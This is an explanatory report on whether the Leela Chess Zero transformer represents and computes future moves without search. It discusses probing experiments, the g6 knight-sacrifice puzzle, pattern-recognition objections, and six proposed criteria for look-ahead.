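# Whether a Chess Network Represents Future Positions It Has Not Searched

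## How a chess engine searches and what its network adds

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine, a program that chooses a move in a given chess position. Like other strong engines, it searches, trying out moves and the replies to them before choosing one. Older engines such as Deep Blue, which beat the reigning world champion in 1997, used hand-written rules to evaluate the positions they reached. Leela instead uses a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, are set by training on games the engine has played against itself. The network also plays well without search, which has made it a test case for a wider question about neural networks. When the network picks a move whose benefit comes several turns later, do its internal numbers represent those later turns, or has it only learned in training that moves of that sort tend to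 succeed?

### A knight sacrifice on g6

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain their experiments using a puzzle that White wins by giving away a knight. Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row, counted from White's side. White has a knight on f4 and a rook on d4, and Black's king is in the corner on h8 behind a pawn on h7. White moves the knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn. This moves the pawn off the h-column, and the knight has already left the fourth row, so the rook can move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate.

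In this report, a *move* is one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The puzzle has three moves, with White making the 1st and 3rd and Black the 2nd. A *line* is a sequence of moves by both players, and the *principal variation* is the line in which both sides play their best. A move's *target square* is the square where the moved piece lands. The target square is g6 for both the 1st move and Black's capture, and h4 for the 3rd move.

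A player who looked only two moves ahead would reject the knight move, because White loses a knight and gains nothing in return until the third move. Yet the network ranks it first without any search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the puzzle through the same Leela network and found that it gives the knight move a probability of 70.7%. The second most likely move, a quiet pawn move to a4, gets 5.8%.

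### How the engine searches

For any position, the network produces two outputs. The *policy* assigns a probability to each legal move. The *value* forecasts the game's result as probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the player to move. The engine uses both in its *external search*, which runs outside the network and calls it repeatedly. This search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero of 2018. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for every move it tries.

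According to Sandmann and colleagues, the program stores three numbers for each legal move in each position of the tree: the probability P that the policy gave the move, the number of times N that the search has visited it, and the average value Q of the positions evaluated below it. The program then repeats a short cycle.

1. Starting from the root, the program follows the most promising move at each position until it arrives at a position it has not yet evaluated.
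2. It runs the network once on that position. The policy supplies the probabilities P for the moves available there, and the value supplies a forecast.
3. It passes the forecast (the win probability minus the loss probability) back up the path and averages it into each Q on the way. The sign flips at every move, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

"Most promising" has an exact meaning. At each position the program picks the move a with the highest score

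Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N(a)),

where c is a factor that grows slowly as visits accumulate. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves to which the policy gave a high probability, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. Take the puzzle's 70.7% and 5.8% as the two values of P, set c to 2 for the sake of illustration, and suppose that the program has made 100 visits from the root, 60 of them to the knight move and 4 to the pawn move. The second term then comes to 2 × 0.707 × 10 / 61, or about 0.23, for the knight move, and 2 × 0.058 × 10 / 5, also about 0.23, for the pawn move. With the bonuses level, the next visit goes to whichever of the two has the better average. A high policy probability buys a move many early visits, but after that its results have to justify more.

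The program gives checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule their exact scores without using the network. Black has only one reply to the knight move, so a search that keeps following that move reaches the rook on h4 within a few cycles. The program then includes a certain win in the knight move's average, and the search visits the move more often. When the engine reaches its limit on time or positions, it plays the move with the most visits.

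### What the network has not searched

The studies of look-ahead test the network without building a search tree or trying any moves. They give it one position, run it once from input to output (a *forward pass*) and read off the policy. Sandmann and colleagues note that the full engine plays the policy's top move when its search budget is a single position.

Even in normal play, the network receives each position as a separate input. The search combines the network's outputs in a tree that the network cannot access. So a future position counts as unsearched when no program has set it up and run the network on it. In the puzzle, the input still shows the knight on f4, the pawn on h7 and the rook on d4. If the network's internal numbers carry information about a rook on h4, the network computed that information from the current board.

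A program can also play without a tree by making every legal move in turn, running the network on each resulting position and choosing the move that leads to the best value. This method falls outside this definition. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) tests both value-based players of this kind and policy-based players. It puts the average number of legal moves at a conservative 20, so a value-based player needs about 20 forward passes where a policy-based player needs one. Those 20 passes amount to an external search one move deep. A good move from a value-based player would therefore be little evidence of look-ahead inside the network, because the program has already given the network the positions that come next.

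Leela's network originally takes in the current position and the seven before it, but no future positions. Jenner and colleagues wanted to make small changes to positions and compare the results, and inventing a plausible history for each altered board would have been awkward. They therefore trained the network a little further until it behaved the same with or without the history, and then gave it only the current board. Sandmann and colleagues mostly kept the original version and supplied the real history from the games the puzzles came from.

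### Training on visit counts

The policy is trained on self-play games rather than puzzles. For each position, the engine runs a search, and the policy's training target for each move is the percentage of the search's visits that went to it. If 90 of 100 visits went to one move, its target is 90%. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. This is the sum, over all legal moves, of the target percentage times the negative logarithm of the policy's probability. The penalty is large when the policy gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often. The value output is trained to predict the game's final result.

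AlphaZero-style training is a loop in which the network guides a search, the search plays better than the network alone, and the network then learns to imitate the search. According to Monroe and colleagues, producing the games typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position. Jenner and colleagues report that the network in the look-ahead studies was trained without this loop, on the recorded search results of an earlier Leela model. Either way, the policy has to approximate in one forward pass the result of a search that used hundreds.

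The training targets depend on what happens further down the tree, so a network that computed something about later moves could predict them better. This gives some reason to expect look-ahead. But the penalty applies only to the output. A network that recognised king-in-the-corner patterns and had learned which sacrifices go with them would incur the same penalty as one that looked ahead, if both produced the same percentages. The training objective therefore specifies what the network should predict, but not how it arrives at the prediction.

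The policy is trained to predict the search's visit counts. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call the policy a distilled approximation of the search and stress that these counts are a noisy guide to the move that wins most often for a player who cannot search. Some of the noise comes from the scoring rule above, which keeps sending visits to any move with an appreciable policy probability, so the counts spread over several moves wherever more than one is reasonable. During self-play, the engine also adds random noise to the probabilities at the root to make the search explore. The policy therefore learns to predict some effects of the search procedure as well as which moves are good.

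### Inside the network

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes a set of items called tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. Monroe and colleagues defend this design partly on the grounds that it makes the network easier to study, since researchers can attribute its internal numbers to particular squares. They can ask what information the network stores at h4, for example, which would make little sense if each token stood for a whole position.

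The input records which piece, if any, stands on each square, along with general facts such as castling rights. For every square, it also lists the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move, regardless of the current position. The input therefore already connects d4 to h4, but the network must still compute which pieces can move between them, whether anything blocks the way and whether the move is good.

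From this input, the network computes a list of 768 numbers for each square, then revises the lists in 15 successive stages called *layers*. Each layer computes something from the current lists, adds the results to them and rescales them. The lists, as they are updated from layer to layer, are called the *residual stream*. Information that an early layer adds to a square's list can remain there for later layers to use. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a given input, in the residual stream and elsewhere, are its *activations*.

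A layer has two parts. One processes each square separately, and the other, *attention*, moves information between squares. Attention consists of 24 *attention heads* working in parallel. For each receiving square, a head assigns a weight to each of the 64 squares, with the weights adding up to one, and then brings in a blend of information from those squares in proportion to the weights. If a head's weight from h4 to g6 is close to one, it is mostly copying information from h4 to g6. To set the weights, the head compares a short list of numbers from the receiving square (the query) with one from each sending square (the key), and adds a correction that a separate component computes from the whole board. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, so the network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million in total.

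Jenner and colleagues report that the network has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give roughly 95 million for the same model. The difference does not affect the evidence on look-ahead.

After the last layer, the policy output scores each move from just two squares, the one the piece leaves (the source square) and the one it lands on. The score for the knight move depends on the final numbers at f4 and g6. The coming mate on h4 can therefore raise that score only if attention, the only route between squares, carries information about the mate to f4 or g6 by the final layer. The network then removes illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the knight move's probability could also rise because the scores of other moves fell. The value output instead pools all 64 squares into one forecast.

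Experiments that interfere with the network usually measure the change in a move's probability in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero, and the knight move's 70.7% has log odds of about 0.88. Reducing the log odds by 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, and would take the knight move from 70.7% to about 35%. Log odds are useful for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A fall from 99% to 95% is only four percentage points, but it multiplies the chance of some other move by five, and in log odds it is about as large as a fall from 50% to 16%.

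### T82 and BT4

The network described so far is called T82-768x15x24h, or T82, after its dimensions of 768 numbers per square, 15 layers and 24 heads. It was the strongest model that the Leela project officially supported when Jenner and colleagues began their work, but the project had released two stronger models, BT3 and BT4, by the time they published. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) study BT4 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

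The two networks are closely related. Miłosz and colleagues, who start from the same released network as Lin and colleagues, describe the older one, T82, as a smaller member of the same lineage, which treats each square as a token. But the two networks were trained separately and have different parameters. An attention head that does a particular job in T82 may have no counterpart at the same place in BT4, or anywhere in it. A finding about one network's internal workings is therefore at most a hypothesis about the other's until someone repeats the experiment there.

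## The difference between representing a line and computing it

When T82 ranks the knight move first in the g6 puzzle, its policy output does not include the rook's later move to h4, because that move is not yet legal. Any information the network holds about the rook's move must be in its activations. Whether the information is there and how it got there are separate questions, and some notation helps to distinguish them.

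### Notation for a line

Let s₀ be the position on the board. Let T(s, a) be the position that the rules of chess give after move a in position s, and let π(s) be the move the policy ranks first in s. The line then runs as follows.

- a₁ = π(s₀) and s₁ = T(s₀, a₁)
- a₂ = π(s₁) and s₂ = T(s₁, a₂)
- a₃ = π(s₂)

In the puzzle, a₁ is the knight's move to g6, a₂ is the pawn's capture and a₃ is the rook's move to h4. (The subscripted a₁ is a move, not the corner square a1.) The same π is used for both players because the network's input always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move.

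These are the moves the network would rank first if a program ran it on each position in turn. They match the principal variation only where the network plays well. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that T82 solves, since they had no reason to expect a network to represent the correct line in a puzzle it gets wrong.

A network *represents* a₃ if its activations on s₀ encode a₃ in a form that the network uses. It *computes* the line if some of its intermediate stages stand for s₁ and s₂, or for their relevant parts, and a₃ depends on those stages.

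*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the general point that this definition of computing follows, which is that explaining a system's behaviour by a computation usually seems to commit us to the system having internal states that mirror the computation's variables. Here the variables are the positions and moves in the list above. Suppose researchers found the internal state that stands for s₂ and edited it to put the pawn back on h7. If the network computes the line, a₃ should change, because a rook on h4 would no longer give check.

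A forward pass cannot follow the list exactly, because finding π(s₀) takes all 15 layers and leaves none for the two further runs the list requires. A network that computed the line would need an internal substitute for π that takes less computation. It would also have to consider a₃ before settling on a₁, whereas the list begins with a₁. It might follow a candidate for a₁ forward, or it might start from an attractive mate and work back to the move that prepares it. Jenner told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the experiments do not distinguish between these procedures. Either would count as computing the line if the rook's move depends on a stage in which f4 and h7 are empty.

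### Information in a usable form

Carrying information about a₃ is a weak requirement. Every item in the list depends only on the items before it, so for a given network, s₀ determines a₃. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defines carrying information by *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and requires only that this amount be above zero. Suppose that over a large set of puzzles the 3rd move is equally likely to land on any of the 64 squares. Someone who has not seen the board lacks log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information about the target square, and s₀ supplies all six. The raw input therefore carries information about a₃ before any layer processes it, because mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to extract the move.

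The philosopher David Kirsh proposed that information is more explicit for a given creature the less computation the creature needs to extract it. The numeral 5 and the phrase "fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but a reader of the phrase has to work out the root. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also treats explicitness as a continuous dimension. That suits a layered network, in which a₃ might start out as hard to extract as the fifth root and become easier to extract with each layer.

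A result from Jenner and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained a *probe*, a small model that reads a chosen fact from a network's activations, to find the 3rd move's target square. The probe's accuracy reached 92% on T82 but only about 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, though both networks received the whole board. But Kirsh's measure is relative to a reader, which here is the probe, and the network's own later layers may never use what the probe extracts easily.

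Representation therefore requires that the system use the information. *Representation in large language models* adds to its information condition that the system can exploit the information and that doing so supports its behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also requires both information and use. A network can use information about a future move even if that information doesn't decide which move it plays. Sandmann and colleagues study puzzles in which T82 arrives at the right move partway through its layers and then drops it. They ask whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or runs normally and something else overrides it. If something overrides it, the network still uses the future move a₃, which raises the correct move's score, but not enough for the network to choose that move.

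### Future moves and future positions

Two moves into the puzzle, s₂ differs from s₀ on only three squares. The knight has left f4, the pawn has left h7, and a black pawn stands on g6. Anyone who knows s₀, the two moves and the rules can work this out, so a future position adds no information beyond s₀ and the moves that lead to it, but it puts that information in a different form. A network could mark g6 and h4 as destinations of upcoming moves without recording that h7 will be empty. Another network could record that the h-column will be open without having selected a rook move.

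In a post accompanying the paper by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner recalls that the project's first idea was to probe for future boards and explains why this was hard. One difficulty is that linear probes can only add up activations with fixed weights, so whether a probe succeeds may depend on how the researcher encodes the future board.

Suppose a network stored two numbers for every square, showing whether it is occupied in s₀ and whether it is occupied in s₂. A linear probe could recover whether a square is occupied in s₂, but not whether its occupancy changes between s₀ and s₂, though that label seems just as natural. To detect changes, the probe's score would have to be high for f4 (occupied, then empty) and g6 (empty, then occupied), and low for d4 (occupied both times) and g4 (empty both times). No choice of weights allows this, because the scores for f4 and g6 add up to the same total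 as the scores for d4 and g4. A researcher who tried only the change label would wrongly conclude that the network held no future board.

The other difficulty is that there is no single future board to look for. Jenner lists three things a network might hold:

- **The likeliest board.** One move into the puzzle, this is the board with the knight on g6.
- **A distribution over boards.** Going by T82's policy, the board with the knight on g6 would get a weight of 0.707, the board with White's pawn on a4 a weight of 0.058, and so on through the legal moves.
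- **Boards conditional on a move.** The network would hold one board for the case where the knight goes to g6 and another for the case where the pawn goes to a4, without weighing them against each other.

A probe trained to find one possible future position can miss the others, and the possibilities multiply with each further move. Researchers do not face this problem when they probe for the *current* board, as they have done with networks that receive only a list of the moves played, because only one answer is right.

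Jenner and colleagues probed for moves instead. Jenner told Filan that they chose puzzles in which the opponent has one clear reply, so that there is a single future move to look for. Their probing result is therefore about a₃, and it would stand even if T82 did not represent anything resembling s₂.

Other descriptions of the same network are less precise. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, writes that the network can process "information about board states up to seven moves ahead". Such information can be much less than a full board state. For example, the fact that a rook will stand on h4 is information about the final position of the puzzle, but it doesn't specify what is on the other 63 squares.

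### Three networks that solve the puzzle

Imagine three networks that agree with one another on every puzzle in a test set, down to the 70.7% for the knight move.

The *lookup table* has an entry for each position in the set, and each entry lists the whole line. When the board matches an entry, the network marks the target square of the third move, in this case h4. The mark has the same form whichever entry produced it.

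The *recogniser* checks whether, in s₀, the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, a rook or queen can move to the h-file, and nothing guards h4. If all four conditions hold, the network marks h4.

The *simulator* keeps a working copy of the board. On the copy, it moves the knight to g6, captures it with the pawn, finds that the rook can then give mate, and marks h4.

Suppose that in each of the three networks, the knight move's score rises only if the mark is present. A probe trained to find the mark will then be equally accurate on all three, and erasing the mark will prevent the score from rising in any of them. By the definitions above, all three networks represent a₃ because they carry it and use it, but only the simulator computes the line.

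| | Lookup table | Recogniser | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the mark on h4 | A stored entry for this exact position | A set of checks on s₀ | A search of s₂ for a mating move |
| Internal state that stands for s₂ | None | None | The working copy, with f4 and h7 empty and a black pawn on g6 |
| Effect of putting the pawn back on h7 in that state | No such state to alter | No such state to alter | The mark on h4 disappears |
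| Response to a black bishop added on d2, which can block the mate | No entry, so no answer | Correct if training taught this exception | Correct if it simulates one move further |

The chess lookup table resembles a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. The machine holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list of sensible answers that its programmers stored in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet differ in their internal processing in a way that makes one intelligent and the other not. He allows that Martians whose minds worked on different principles from ours could still be intelligent.

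Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but denies that its internal processes are the reason. This dispute does not affect the chess case, where the question is how T82 processes a position, not whether it is intelligent. Block's argument still shows that outputs alone cannot answer that question, because even if two networks gave the same output on every possible position, one could be a simulator and the other a lookup table.

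In practice, T82 cannot be a lookup table for all of chess. It has roughly 100 million parameters, far fewer than the number of possible positions. A recogniser needs far less storage, because one set of checks covers every position with the same features.

### Multi-move pattern recognition

p.b., a commenter on Jenner's post, argued that T82 may be a recogniser and used this same puzzle to explain how. In *multi-move pattern recognition*, a network recognises a position as one where a known sequence works, without going through the sequence.

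A network might start by learning that sacrificing a knight on g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-column. It would then sometimes propose the sacrifice where it fails. For example, a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, and a black knight on g2 can capture the rook on h4. As training corrects these errors, the network would learn many details and conditions for this one type of position.

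The finished recogniser would produce the main experimental findings. It has to keep information about h4, because the safety of that square is one of its conditions, and it would make errors if a researcher erased that information. In p.b.'s words, the difference between look-ahead and pattern recognition is "not whether this information is there but how it got there". On this view, experiments that locate the information cannot distinguish between the two explanations, even in principle.

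Finding general-purpose machinery in the network does not show that it computes a line. The commenter accepts that T82 has circuits (groups of components that do a particular job) that work out whether a piece can get from one square to another. But suppose that no position in training had a piece blocking the mate on h4. A circuit that detected the bishop's route to h6 would not lower the knight move's score, because training never connected the two. A simulator would play through the moves, reach the bishop's reply and reject the sacrifice, even if it had never been trained on this combination of pieces. This difference should grow with depth, because the number of possible continuations increases so fast that almost every deep combination is new.

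This is a serious objection to any argument that rests on probes alone, but it is somewhat weaker in the bishop example. The bishop's route from d2 to h6 runs through e3, f4 and g5, and in s₀ the white knight blocks it on f4. The knight also blocks the rook's path along the fourth row. So the recogniser cannot just check which pieces can reach which squares on the current board. It has to treat f4 as empty, as it is in s₁ and s₂.

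A defender of the pattern account can answer that the network learned to disregard the knight in this particular pattern. The question is then whether T82 has one mechanism that discounts a departing piece wherever it matters, or a separate learned exception for each pattern. Jenner replied to the comment that some of the evidence, mainly the attention heads, points to mechanisms for considering future moves that work across many kinds of position. This is the right kind of evidence, but the commenter already grants that the parts are general, so the evidence needs to show that the network also has a general way of combining them.

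The commenter also described an experiment that might distinguish looking ahead from recognising patterns. A model would be trained both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, with one tactical motif included in the move training but left out of the checkmate training. A model that looks ahead could still predict these checkmates by following the moves it learned until it reached mate. A model that only recognises patterns would fail, because it never learned to connect this motif with checkmate.

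Jenner expected the prediction to carry over if the motif was narrow, and thought it plausible for broader motifs if both predictions came from simple outputs on a shared network. T82 has roughly this design, since its policy and value outputs use the same 15 layers. A success would therefore be hard to interpret, because the checkmate output might rely on a pattern that the shared layers had learned to recognise for choosing moves. Failure would be stronger evidence against look-ahead than success would be for it. The commenter had also started to collect positions with surprising solutions, on which a recogniser should do worse than a simulator.

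### A plan that exists only in the play

A network can also play the whole line without representing h4 at the start. In his essay "A Cure for the Common Code", the philosopher Daniel Dennett reports that the designer of one chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to an instruction or a belief that the queen should come out early.

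Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, examines how a chess program could tend to bring its queen out early without any internal state that represents this tendency. One of his answers is that part of the information may lie in the program's surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" will take a driver to a house, but nobody could work out where the house is from them without a map or making the drive. Similarly, a program with poor tactics for controlling the centre might bring its queen out early because good opponents keep forcing it to.

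T82 could in principle solve the puzzle without representing the rook's mating move, a₃, at s₀. It might rank the knight move first there merely because checks against a cornered king tend to do well. After Black's forced capture, the program would run the network again on s₂, where the mate is one move away and easy to find. The play would look planned, but a probe at s₀ would find little trace of a₃, so the 92% accuracy is evidence against this explanation.

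Cummins also distinguishes executing a rule from representing it. A rubber band stretches when pulled, but it does not represent the rule "if pulled, stretch". Similarly, a chess program could execute the rule "if it is early, move the queen out" while representing only the position and the stage of the game. In a trained network, the parameters determine which rules it executes, and anything it represents about a particular position would be in its activations. T82's parameters might make it disregard the knight on f4 when it checks the rook's path. It would then correctly account for the knight's later absence without any activation representing f4 as empty. A recogniser could work this way, but a simulator would need that activation.

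According to Cummins, the two kinds of system should also make different mistakes. An experienced repairer follows the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug". A novice knows that an unplugged appliance won't start and has to infer from this that the plug is worth checking. Both check the plug, but the experienced repairer is faster, and they will make mistakes in different cases. This is a reason to study a chess network's errors as well as its successes.

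### Expected futures learned from experience

A system can represent future positions, not just future moves, without computing a line. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the *successor representation*, which describes each state by the states that tend to follow it. Two states with similar futures get similar descriptions, even if the states themselves look different.

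The explanatory note *Successor Representations* writes the idea in terms of features. Let φ(s) be 1 if a white rook stands on h4 in position s, and 0 if not. The successor feature for s₀ is the expected sum

ψ(s₀) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + γ³φ(s₃) + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later positions less weight. In the puzzle, the rook reaches h4 in s₃ and the game ends there. With γ = 0.9 and play that always follows the line, ψ(s₀) is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If play follows the line only 70% of the time, and the rook never reaches h4 otherwise, it is about 0.51.

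The system learns these numbers from games. Each time a position s leads to a next position s′, it moves its estimate of ψ(s) slightly towards φ(s) + γψ(s′). Over many games, these updates carry the information that a rook tends to arrive on h4 back from s₃ to s₂, then to s₁ and finally to s₀. The system can then produce the figure of 0.73 for s₀ directly, without an intermediate stage that represents s₁ or s₂, because it worked through the steps one at a time during training.

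ψ is a weighted average over future positions, which makes it close to one of Jenner's possibilities for future boards. A version that also takes the first move as an input gives a separate average for each move. But the average discards the order of events. A value of 0.51 could mean a 70% chance of a rook on h4 after three moves, or a higher chance of one after five or six. The average also depends on the play that the system learned from. If a black bishop appears on d2, the value will be wrong unless the system has learned to tell such positions apart.

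Dayan's example is a navigation task, in which the system can visit the same places many times. Most chess positions never recur, so a network would have to generalise from similar ones. T82's value output is a forecast of this type for a single feature, the result of the game. Its training did not directly reward forecasts of where particular pieces will stand, but it may have learned some because they help to predict the result or the move the search chooses. A probe could find a future rook on h4 in such a network even if no part of the network computed the capture on g6.

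### Whether computing a line comes in degrees

Jenner answered the pattern-recognition argument by denying that there is a sharp boundary. Suppose a network has learned from examples that a bishop on h6 can block a rook's mate from h4. It might fail to apply this when the rook is on h3. It might apply it only along the h-column, to all rook mates, to bishop mates as well, or even to a rook that traps a queen. A network at the far end of this range would have no specialised chess knowledge, and its success would depend only on the problem's depth and branching. Jenner regards that as an idealised limit that even human players do not reach, and guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

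The commenter replied that everything on this scale short of the limit is still pattern recognition. On this view, look-ahead means going to the later position and examining it, whether the system can do this in many kinds of position or only a few.

Jenner's scale measures *breadth*, the range of positions that one mechanism covers, while the commenter is concerned with *steps*, whether the network has intermediate stages that represent later positions. A network could take steps in only one narrow kind of position, for example by updating an internal board only for sacrifices next to a cornered king, and successor features could cover a wide range of positions without any steps. Breadth is still evidence of steps. A mechanism that handles many unfamiliar combinations is more likely to be working through the moves, because otherwise it would need a very long list of exceptions.

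A network can also compute a step more or less fully, because a stage can represent more or less of a position. A full simulator would update all 64 squares after each move. A simpler network could record only that f4 and h7 will be empty and infer that the rook can reach h4 and give check. It would still compute the line in the puzzle, since those are the parts of s₂ that make the mate possible. It would fail in positions where another square mattered, such as one where the black pawn's arrival on g6 opens or closes a path for another piece.

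The same player may also choose moves differently from one position to the next. In a fast game, the commenter would check the conditions for the pattern and play the knight sacrifice instantly, but has to calculate an unfamiliar combination move by move. T82 may vary in a similar way. Jenner told Filan that his best guess is that the network always does some look-ahead, but that this often has little influence on the output because simpler rules of thumb have already determined the move.

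## Criteria for saying that a network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues' loose working definition is that a network looks ahead if it represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its present move. Jenner told Filan that these have to be specific moves. In the g6 puzzle, representing the rook's move to h4 counts, but a general expectation of an attack on the king does not.

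The team had hoped to find a clear search tree inside the network. Jenner said that they settled for a broader definition, mainly because it described what they could show the network doing. That definition covers all three imagined networks, including the lookup table, so stronger claims about T82 need more demanding tests.

### Look-ahead, search and objectives

Look-ahead requires following only one line, whereas *internal search* also requires comparing several lines inside the network. A network might calculate that a knight sacrifice fails and then choose a safe-looking pawn move without examining what comes after it. In his post about the study, Jenner gives this as an example of look-ahead that arguably isn't search. The study's puzzles each have a single best line, so its experiments do not test for search. Jenner strongly suspects that T82 sometimes compares lines, but his evidence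 is anecdotal. A commenter on the post thought this likely because a network that can follow one line should have the capacity to follow several in parallel.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines a stricter concept. It calls a system an optimiser only if the system searches for options that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A chess network would therefore need an identifiable part that represents winning. Jenner connects this with *retargetable* search, in which replacing the goal in that part would make the same search pursue the new goal.

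A network can look ahead without having an explicit objective. It could follow the knight sacrifice to its end and evaluate the final position with hundreds of chess-specific rules, none of which represents winning. Jenner expects any search in T82 to be chess-specific in this way and thinks a retargetable search is unlikely, although the team did not look for one. He also doubts that their results could distinguish a network whose objective is winning from one whose objective is something else that usually coincides with winning.

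### Information for now and information for later

The working definition requires the network to use the future move for its *present* choice. Research on language models shows why this matters. A language model produces text one token at a time, using a forward pass for each, and later passes can read the activations from earlier ones. Researchers can partly predict later tokens from these activations. Wu, Morris and Levine propose two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). In *pre-caching*, the model computes something for use at a later token, even though it does not help with the present one. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what helps with the present token, and this happens to be useful later too.

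To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used *myopic training*, which prevents an error at a later token from adjusting how the model computes its activations at earlier tokens. Normal training allows this adjustment, which rewards preparation. The loss of accuracy under myopic training, called the *myopia gap*, measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

The first test used an artificial task that requires preparation. At each step the model receives a random number x and must output either that number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The model doesn't need the newest number's sine at the step where the number arrives, but computing it then saves the model from computing ten sines at once later. When the answer was always the sum, the normally trained model had an error of 0.0074. The myopic model's error was 1.26, the same as for a model that always outputs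 zero.

On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 showed much less pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation, but pre-caching became more important in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs. In the language model Gemma 2, features that served the present token contributed more to predicting tokens further ahead than pre-cached features did.

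T82 cannot pre-cache in this sense, because the program does not pass activations from s₀ to the forward pass on s₂. The original network does take earlier positions as input, but it receives them as boards. During training, no gradient flows from the error on one position to the network's computation on another. If T82 uses the rook's move to choose the knight move, that information serves the present output, so it would count as breadcrumbs in Wu and colleagues' scheme. Breadcrumbs are an alternative to planning ahead in a language model, but look-ahead in a chess network means using a future move to choose the present one.

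The work on language models does give a reason to be cautious about probes. T82 applies the same parameters to every position, including positions like s₂ in which a rook can give mate at once. Training on those positions might produce a detector for mates on the h-column that also responds weakly to s₀ without affecting the choice of move. A probe could still pick up that response.

### Six criteria

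The following criteria run roughly from weakest to strongest. Each comes with a result that would fail it.

1. *Decoding.* A probe can read the future move from the activations more accurately than suitable baselines allow. The network fails if the probe does equally well on a copy with random parameters, or if a simple rule matches the probe.
2. *Disturbance.* Damaging the representation of the future move changes the present choice. The network fails if the choice stays the same, or if equal damage elsewhere has as large an effect.
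3. *Replacement.* Substituting another future move shifts the choice towards a present move that prepares the new one. The network fails if it only plays worse.
4. *Dependence.* Later steps of the line depend on earlier ones, so altering the represented position changes the move that the network represents as following from it. The network fails if that move stays the same.
5. *Unfamiliar positions.* The process works on combinations of pieces that were absent from training. The network fails if it solves familiar positions but not equally difficult unfamiliar ones.
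6. *Comparison.* The network represents several lines and chooses between them. It fails if only one line ever affects the choice.

A suitable baseline for decoding depends on the puzzles. In 83% of those that Jenner and colleagues used, the 2nd move lands on the same square as the 1st, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. A probe for the 2nd move would therefore have to do better than a rule that always guessed this square. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem in their artificial task because sin(10x) has almost no correlation with x, so a linear probe could find the sine only if the model had already computed it. In chess, the board determines the whole line, so a probe's success does not guarantee that the network had already computed the move.

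Tests that disturb a network's activations need a comparison, because almost any large change to the activations can harm its play. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction found by the probe often made T82 play worse, but so did other changes to the activations, so that experiment is weak evidence about look-ahead. In its main experiments, the team instead intervenes on particular squares and connections and compares the effects with those of similar interventions elsewhere.

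Replacing a represented future move is a more demanding test because researchers must predict what the network will do instead. Suppose one of White's moves prepares mate on h4, another prepares mate on a different square, and the network prefers the first. If researchers replace the represented move to h4 with the other mating move, the network should switch to the move that prepares the other mate. Random damage would be unlikely to cause that particular switch. Jenner said that it would be nice to have an experiment in which adding information from a probe made T82 choose another move, but that the team had no such result.

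Unlike decoding, disturbance and replacement, testing for dependence can show how the mark on h4 got there, because researchers change something earlier in the line, for example by putting the pawn back on h7 in the network's representation of s₂. If the mark remained, the network would probably have derived it from s₀ by some other route.

Researchers can test a network on unfamiliar positions using only the moves it plays, but the familiar and unfamiliar sets should match in the length of the line and the number of plausible replies. A simulator has a limited number of layers in which to follow a line, so it would also fail if the unfamiliar puzzles had much longer lines.

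Jenner described to Filan a small, unpublished trial that is relevant to comparison. In a few positions, either of two first moves began a mating sequence. When the team intervened on one of these moves, the network's forecast stayed high. When they intervened on both, it fell by more than the separate effects would suggest. A forecast that depended on the better of the two lines would behave this way. For example, if two winning lines are worth 0.9 each and a fallback is worth 0.2, removing one line leaves the best value at 0.9, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. But a network that had learned to give a high forecast whenever either of two patterns was present would behave the same way, without following either line. A network might therefore appear to meet the comparison criterion while failing the dependence criterion, so the criteria are only roughly ordered.

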